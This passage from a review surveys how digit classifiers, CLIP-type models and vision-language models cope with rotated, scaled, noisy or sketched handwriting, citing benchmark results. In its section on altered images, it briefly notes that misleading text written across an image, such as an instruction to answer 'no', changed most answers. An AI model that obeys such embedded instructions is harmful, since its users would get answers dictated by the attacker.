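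They tested the search on MNIST digits rotated by any angle, slanted, and scaled by factors between about 0.56 and 1.8. It restored accuracy to 89.8%, while a network trained on digits altered in the same ways scored 98.7%. The search also caused errors on ordinary test digits, of which only 95.1% were read correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network with augmented training. Lindner and colleagues limit these errors with a gate that corrects an image only if its score looks unusual and the search improves that score. On other datasets, the gate preserved most of the accuracy on unaltered images but reduced the gain on altered ones, because it left some of them uncorrected.

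*Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (Kim, Kaba and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to full recovery. Its network read 99.35% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, but only 55.48% of affNIST digits. The paper's search method raised affNIST accuracy to 96.95% when a generative model of clean digits did the scoring, and to 82.64% when the score was calculated from the classifier's own ten outputs. This gap suggests that a classifier that misreads tilted digits also scores unreliably whether they are upright. The search method mattered too, as an older one guided by the same generative model lowered accuracy to 45.97%.

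*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models for scoring. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) argues that a small change in the input could make this method switch abruptly to a different version of the image. The centre of mass avoids this problem because it moves only slightly when the drawing changes slightly. For a single digit on a blank canvas, the fixed procedure also takes much less computation than a search, which took 60 evaluations per image in Lindner and colleagues' main comparison. None of these searches changes the ratio of stroke width to height independently of the digit's shape, so a digit with thick strokes keeps them.

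### Training on altered copies

Augmentation for handwriting usually combines simple alterations with elastic distortion, which imitates the unsteadiness of a hand. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that gives every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement, blurs the displacements with a Gaussian of width σ so that neighbouring pixels move together, multiplies the result by a strength α, and moves the ink accordingly. With σ = 6, α = 36 and random numbers between −1 and 1, a typical pixel moves roughly one pixel horizontally and one vertically. The distortions change at every pass through the training set, so the network hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice.

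They added scaling of up to 12.5% and rotation of up to 12.5 degrees. For seven networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units, the average error on the MNIST test set fell from 1.80% to 0.69%. They suggest rotating 1s and 7s only half as far as other digits, because the two are easily confused and an altered image is useful only if its label is still correct.

The 35-network system that Cireşan and colleagues published a year later used another kind of variety, in the width of the digits. They added six copies of the dataset to the original, each with every digit's bounding box scaled to a single width, and these widths ranged from 10 to 20 pixels. They trained five networks on each of the seven versions. Single networks averaged 0.44% error, and averaging the outputs of all 35 gave 0.23%. A single network trained on all seven versions together did worse, at 0.52%, so the extra copies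 helped by making the networks' mistakes differ rather than by improving any one network. All these errors were measured on the ordinary MNIST test set, so they are weak evidence of how the system would handle a visitor's drawing.

### Alterations missing from the training data

Mu and Gilmer tested how much augmentation helps with alterations it doesn't include. They trained their baseline CNN, which had already learned ordinary digits, on digits altered with corruptions from their original list of 31. The table gives its accuracy on some of the MNIST-C test sets. For the third column, they trained it on the 30 corruptions other than the one being tested.

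| Test images | No altered digits in training | All corruptions except this one | All 31 | Only this one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% | 96.88% | 99.07% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% | 97.54% | 99.39% |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 94.33% | 97.39% | 99.13% |
| Shear | 97.68% | 96.87% | 98.16% | 99.26% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 98.21% | 99.28% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% | 95.72% | 99.11% |
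| Mean of the fifteen | 90.68% | 92.15% | 97.50% | 99.13% |

Training a classifier on one type of corruption nearly eliminates the errors that corruption causes. Even for translation, where the baseline misread more than 40% of digits, the error rate falls below 1%. Training on all 31 corruptions together works almost as well and only slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary digits, from 99.22% to 99.06%.

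Only the third column resembles real use, because visitors will draw digits in ways the developer didn't think of. Accuracy on translated digits improved by 31 points, even though translation wasn't in the training data. This may be because the list also contains rotation, shear and elastic distortion, which all move ink to new places. But if so, results for scale should have improved too, and instead the error rate more than tripled, from 4.0% to 14.6%. Mean accuracy rose by 1.5 points only because of translation. Over the other fourteen corruptions, it fell from 93.1% to 92.5%.

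The network evidently learned to handle particular alterations without learning the general rule that a digit's shape matters and its presentation doesn't. It is hard to predict whether training on some alterations will help or hurt its performance on others. Similarly, training Jansson and Lindeberg's CNN on sizes from 20 to 80 pixels gave it almost no advantage on smaller digits. The experiment offers no direct guidance on stroke width, because none of the alterations that Mu and Gilmer describe simply thickens or thins the strokes. A developer who expects thick brushes should include thick strokes in training and not count on shifts and rotations to cover them.

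Changing what the network optimises hasn't proved to be a way around this. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* first used a trial network to find the eight pairs of letters it confused most, such as I and L. It then trained a new network with an extra penalty whenever the internal representation of, say, an I wasn't closer to "I" than to "L" by a set margin. It also trained a comparison network on the same images without the penalty.

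Average accuracy over ten altered test sets rose from 95.38% to 95.43%. The new network improved most on thickened strokes, where it corrected 143 mistakes and made 114 new ones. That difference has a p-value of 0.08 on its own, but 0.81 after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by ten. Each network was trained only once, so the small gains could become losses with another random start.

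The comparison network made 908 mistakes on unaltered letters. Of these, 614 were within the eight pairs, including 344 between I and L. Grabowski found the same confusion and traced it to handwriting in which a capital I and a small l are both a plain vertical line. EMNIST labels the small l as L, so correcting size, position or stroke width could not separate such letters, and neither could more augmentation.

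### What each repair needs to know in advance

The fixed correction procedure requires exact knowledge of how the training images were made. Yadav and Bottou found that a half-pixel difference in centring raised the error substantially. The drawing must also contain only one character, on a background that the software can remove reliably. The procedure needs hardly any information about visitors' habits, because it turns a digit drawn in the corner and the same digit drawn in the centre into the same image.

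Searching at test time needs a list of possible transformations. Lindner and colleagues assume that the list includes whatever happened to the image, and they set their gate using digits altered in the same ways. The search also needs a good measure of what a typical digit looks like, as the difference between 82.64% and 96.95% in Kim and colleagues' results shows.

To augment the training data, the developer has to know how much drawings vary in use and how far a drawing can be altered before its correct label changes. Labelled drawings from visitors can show that variation directly, but only for the kinds of people who contributed them.

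On a drawing page, the developer can combine the two repairs and rely less on guesswork. Cropping, scaling and centring fix the drawing's size and position, and the stroke width after scaling follows from the brush width and the drawing's original height. With the 20-pixel brush and drawings between 70 and 260 pixels high, it ranges from 1.5 to 5.7 pixels. The developer can calculate this range before the page goes live and train the classifier on strokes of those widths, leaving out digits whose holes have closed.

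## Handwriting and sketches in large pretrained models

Training a classifier on altered digits helps mainly with the alterations its developer included. The largest image models see far more variety, because they learn from millions or even billions of pictures of every kind. If a digit classifier fails only because its training data lacks variety, these models should read a drawing at almost any size and in any position.

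A CLIP-type model has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images makes each image's numbers resemble those of its own caption. To classify a digit, the model compares the image with ten short texts, one per digit, and picks the closest. Researchers call the resulting accuracy zero-shot because this method needs no labelled digits. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, usually by feeding the output of an image network (the encoder) to a language model.

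Researchers have given these models three tasks that are easy to confuse: naming a drawing, judging whether two drawings match after one has changed, and answering a question about a slightly altered image. The right answer for the same picture can differ between tasks. For example, an upside-down 6 should be named a 9, but it still matches the original 6 after a rotation.

### Naming digits, letters and sketches

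CLIP-type models are surprisingly poor at naming MNIST digits. According to *MIEB* (2025), a large comparison of image models, eight versions of Google's SigLIP score between 80.9% and 88.6% zero-shot. The linear classifier that LeCun and colleagues tested in 1998 scored 88%. On the photographs of STL-10, the same eight models score between 97.6% and 99.3%. Larger input images don't seem to help with digits, as accuracy is 83.6% for the 224-pixel version and 82.9% for the 512-pixel version.

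The image network may still capture the shapes well. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) kept CLIP's image network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using labelled MNIST digits. This method, called linear probing, reached 98.2% or 98.8% accuracy, depending on the version of CLIP. If SigLIP is similar, most of its errors come from matching the digits to their names.

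Vision-language models have a clearer advantage on messy handwriting. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) examines 229 exam answers that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got right and a detector trained, like Grabowski's, on EMNIST letters got wrong. The detector found no letter in 92 of them and named the wrong letter in 137. Some answers required a judgement about the page, such as which of several marks the student meant. Others contained cursive or European letter forms that EMNIST lacks, or a cell border that the detector couldn't distinguish from a letter stroke. The 229 cases leave out answers that only Gemini got wrong, so they show where broad training helps but not by how much.

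Unlike a classifier with ten outputs, a vision-language model can also decline to answer. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe 5 of 2,465 images, each time explaining that the writing was too hard to read. Those five were unusually hard even for a fluent Urdu reader. InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, wrote fluent, grammatical Urdu unrelated to the handwriting.

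Reports on sketches seem to conflict. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025), in *O3SLM*, write that large vision-language models struggle to understand hand-drawn sketches, and attribute this to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and instructions. But Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, found that six such models correctly named between 94.5% and 97.5% of sketched objects. Their test was easy because the models chose from only seven names, such as dog, guitar and house, and received each sketch together with a rotated copy, so they could identify the object from the upright one.

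*Perception Before Simulation* (2026) tests hand drawing more directly by comparing people's sketches with computer-generated ones of the same eight mechanical systems. Qwen3-VL-32B had to turn each sketch into working simulation code. Using a method that first converts the sketch into a structured description, it succeeded with seven of the eight generated sketches, and with eight, six and seven in three hand-drawn sets, so the success rate was 87.5% for both kinds of sketch. A simpler method solved only two of the eight in every set, so the choice of method clearly mattered more than who drew the sketch. However, a test with only eight systems could easily miss a moderate drop in accuracy on hand-drawn sketches.

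Large pretrained models still have difficulty with fine distinctions of shape. *Shape vs. Context* (February 2026) uses a series of images that gradually change one Japanese character, *so*, into a similar one, *n*. At the end of the series, people almost always chose *n*. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same trend but chose *n* less often than people did, and that GPT-5.1 shifted back towards *so* at the very end, where the image looks most like *n*. The characters were based on printed fonts, so unusual handwriting can't explain the errors.

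### Judging whether two drawings match

Qiu and colleagues tested matching with images ranging from unfamiliar symbols to photographs. They used 1,623 handwritten Omniglot characters from 50 scripts, including Greek, Glagolitic and Braille. They added 52 English letters in Times New Roman, 52 handwritten ones, and 800 pictures of objects, divided equally among photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The second image in each pair is a changed copy of either the first image, which makes the pair a match, or a different one. Half the pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

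The size test shrank the second character to between 10% and 90% of its original size and filled the rest of the frame with white. Shrinking a character also thins its strokes in proportion, so the test doesn't isolate stroke width. The rotation test turned characters by 10 to 90 degrees, and a third test showed the same image twice. The table gives the accuracy of the two strongest of the six models.

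| Characters | GPT-5.2: unchanged | GPT-5.2: shrunk | GPT-5.2: rotated | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unchanged | Gemini 2.5 Pro: shrunk | Gemini 2.5 Pro: rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times New Roman | 100% | 98.8% | 74.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten English | 99.0% | 98.1% | 67.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Omniglot | 98.8% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 96.7% | 82.6% | 76.9% |

Gemini was much more accurate on photographs than on Omniglot. For changes of size, its accuracy was 99.81% on photographs and 82.56% on Omniglot. For rotation, the paper's main comparison is 92.67% and 76.49% (the table's 76.9% comes from another version of the same result). The angles in that comparison differ, because the photographs were turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. At 10 to 90 degrees, accuracy on photographs was 94.70%, which makes the gap slightly larger. But rotating a photograph by an angle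 like 40 degrees leaves white corners, which may reveal the rotation.

Nine people who did the rotation test on 60 pairs made no mistakes and took less than three seconds per pair on average. The models' errors therefore can't be due to ambiguous pairs, at least for the five kinds of writing that people saw. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Gemini scores here are from an older generation.

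### Why a bias towards "no" matters

With rotated English handwriting, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for every pair, whether or not it matched, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. It also rejected 99.5% of the matching pairs of photographs, although it named the object correctly in every one. The matching score therefore does not measure whether a model recognises what it is shown.

Rewording the question can change a model's score a great deal. Qiu and colleagues first asked whether rotating the first image could produce the second, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted only 6% of the matching pairs in Times New Roman. When they asked it to choose between "same character, rotated" and "different characters", it accepted 81% and still rejected every non-matching pair. Most of its earlier errors on printed letters evidently came from how it handled the question. On Omniglot, the new wording raised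 the share of matching pairs it accepted from 13% to 89% but lowered the share of non-matching pairs it rejected from 95% to 39%, so the model mostly replaced missed matches with false matches.

Examples can also help. Given two labelled pairs from other scripts, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of the matching pairs in Malayalam, up from 34%, while its rejections of non-matching pairs fell only from 94% to 91%. The same examples didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy also hardly changed with the wording. Qiu and colleagues conclude that Gemini has no response bias, but this doesn't follow, because a model can be equally biased towards "no" under every wording. On Omniglot, Gemini accepted 55% of matching pairs and rejected 99% of non-matching ones, so nearly all its errors were rejections of matching pairs.

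Signal detection theory offers a way to separate bias from ability. It assumes that the model forms a noisy estimate of how similar the two images are and answers "yes" above some threshold. If a is the share of matching pairs accepted and r the share of non-matching pairs rejected, a model with a neutral threshold would have an accuracy of

Φ([Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(r)] / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemini on Omniglot, a = 0.551 and r = 0.987 give 88%. For GPT-5.2, a = 0.702 and r = 0.809 give 76%. The published accuracies, 76.9% and 75.6%, make the two models look equally good, but on this reckoning Gemini was considerably better at telling the pairs apart and was held back by a strict threshold. The calculation is rough, since it pools all angles and scripts.

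### Questions about a slightly altered image

People ask a model what is in a picture more often than whether it is a rotated copy of another, and the answer shouldn't depend on a few pixels. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies, and no after the photograph was shifted by two pixels.

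They measured how common this is by altering 560 images, each at most 1,024 pixels across and paired with a question that has only a few possible answers. The cyclic shifts moved images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the share of altered versions that changed the answer and the share of images with at least one such version.

| Alteration | Versions per image | GPT-4o: versions | GPT-4o: images | Gemini 2.0 Flash: versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: images |
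| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | 8 | 8% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 8% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 1 | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Shrinking to 90%, with a border | 2 | 8% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way | 2 | 8% | 15% | 8% | 16% |

The published total for all alterations is much higher, at 93% of images for GPT-4o, but one of those alterations, misleading text written across the image (such as an instruction to answer "no"), affected 92% on its own.

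Rotating an image by 30 degrees changes no more of GPT-4o's answers than shifting it by a few pixels. A likely explanation is that some questions are close calls, so almost any change to the pixels can change the answer. If the models were instead failing to handle a particular alteration, the larger one should change more answers. The changed answers do cluster on certain images. Only 19% of images were affected by at least one of the eight shifts, whereas about 49% would be if each shift independently changed 8% of the answers.

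Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the same conclusion. Its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration on 71% of the questions, and 88% of those answers were right. Its overall accuracy was 78.7%, which implies that it was right on only about 56% of the remaining questions, little better than guessing between two answers. The model's answer for a plainly drawn 7 would probably be more stable, just as a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs in Azulay and Weiss's test.

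Rotation does more harm when the image contains text. For the same Qwen model, rotation changed at least one answer on 26% of document images, compared with 14% of images in a general test. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which uses scientific figures, rotation lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6 to 70.2 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2 to 72.0. Noise lowered their scores by at most 0.3 points. Rotating a figure also tilts its labels, so much of the loss may come from misread text.

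### Increasing the change step by step

Li and colleagues rotated the MNIST test digits in steps of 10 degrees, up to 100 degrees. A test with only one or two angles can't show where a model begins to fail. They used two copies of ResNet-50, one pretrained on ImageNet and one by CLIP's method, and trained a linear classifier on each network's output. The last column gives results for CLIP features with a classifier also trained on digits rotated by 10 to 40 degrees.

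| Rotation | ImageNet, trained on upright digits | CLIP, trained on upright digits | CLIP, trained at 0 to 40 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| 10° | 97.3% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| 20° | 94.7% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| 30° | 89.2% | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| 50° | 68.1% | 55.4% | 94.7% |
| 70° | 44.5% | 40.5% | 80.6% |
| 100° | 34.3% | 34.2% | 49.3% |

With upright training digits, the ImageNet and CLIP networks scored almost the same at the smallest and largest rotations, but the ImageNet network was 13 points ahead at 50 degrees. CLIP's far larger image collection gave no clear advantage, as the CLIP network led only at 90 degrees, by 1.4 points. Training on rotated digits helped a lot, including at angles somewhat beyond those in training. Compared with networks trained from scratch on upright digits, the pretrained networks did slightly worse at small and moderate angles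 and much better at large ones.

Noise was a worse problem. Li and colleagues added random values with a standard deviation of 8% of the intensity range, the mildest of their ten levels. The accuracy of the CLIP version of ResNet-50 fell from 98.1% to 55.4%, more than 40 points below the same design trained from scratch on clean digits. The ImageNet version fell to 39.8%. The researchers suspect that such noise is rare in the pretraining images. Network design also mattered, since a CLIP vision transformer still reached 89.7%. Including this noise level in the training digits raised the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy to 95.9%.

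These experiments show that features learned from a very wide range of images can be more fragile on digits than features learned from digits alone. However, the experiments left the pretrained features unchanged. Training the whole network further might give better results, as it did for ConvNeXt on noisy Tamil characters.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same step-by-step approach to pictures of objects. It used an image generator to produce pictures in 100 ImageNet classes and gradually shift each one towards one of 14 styles or weather conditions, including pencil sketch, cartoon, painting and snow. A small set of extra weights, multiplied by a strength s and added to the generator's own weights, produces each change. A classifier's failure point for a picture is the smallest s at which it gets that picture wrong. Automatic filters removed images that no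 longer showed the right object, but in a human check, about 1% of the remaining images still didn't.

The test covered more than 40 classifiers, and their ranking depended on the strength of the style. With the painting style, for example, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low strength and worse at high strength. With cartoons, most failures came suddenly, at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have begun to label the images "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That label arguably describes the style, so it isn't quite the same mistake as labeling a dog a horse.

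Vision transformers made fewer errors on altered images when they were pretrained on more data or with a different method. Among models of the same size, pretraining on a larger labelled version of ImageNet lowered the relative corruption error, which uses the older network AlexNet as the reference, from 0.93 to 0.72. DINO, a method that first learns from images without labels, reached 0.64 using only the smaller version. These figures are averages over all 14 image changes, not pencil sketches alone, and the images are artificial.

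### Familiar content or a general grasp of shape

Qiu and colleagues argue that vision-language models depend on familiar content and lack a general understanding of shape. Their results on size fit this well. Compared with the test that showed the same image twice, shrinking one of the two characters lowered GPT-5.2's score by 1 point on English handwriting and 19 points on Omniglot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 2 and 14 points. A model that reads both characters as "g" can match them without comparing their curves, but it may have no name to rely on for a Glagolitic letter. More intricate shapes don't seem to be the reason, since a script's visual complexity correlated only weakly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy (−0.18).

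Rotation is harder to explain this way. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini had lower accuracy on rotated English handwriting than on rotated Omniglot characters, most of which are surely less familiar. Adjusting for bias as above makes the two sets about equal (78% and 76% for GPT-5.2, 87% and 88% for Gemini), so the familiar letters still have no clear advantage. The explanation could still hold if the models know English letters only upright. A letter on its side would then be unfamiliar too, much as digits rotated beyond the training range were for CLIP.

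Large models may also be weak at geometry more generally. Ramachandran, Atanov and Zamir (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested them on standard vision tasks and found them notably better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying objects, than at geometric ones, such as estimating depth. Reasoning models like o3 did better on the geometric tasks, so this weakness may be shrinking.

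The image encoders do record orientation. Qiu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the angle between a character and its rotated copy from the encoder's output. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, the classifier chose the right one of nine angles 83% of the time, although the full model scored only 51% on rotated Omniglot pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because finding the angle between two copies of a character doesn't require telling that character from others. Still, the language model makes poor use of the encoder's information about rotation.

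They then trained only the language part of the model further, on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions such as "a sketch of a dog". The descriptions did not mention rotation or size. On new sketches, the model accepted 82% of rotated copies, up from 13%, and still rejected every non-matching pair. Qiu and colleagues take this as proof that familiar content gives the language model access to the shapes. But the model had started with an extreme bias towards "no", and a weakening of that bias could produce the same improvement. They also cite a more relevant experiment, in which other researchers gave random squiggles invented names such as "John" and trained models on them. This improved the models' ability to match such shapes, which people can do without naming them.
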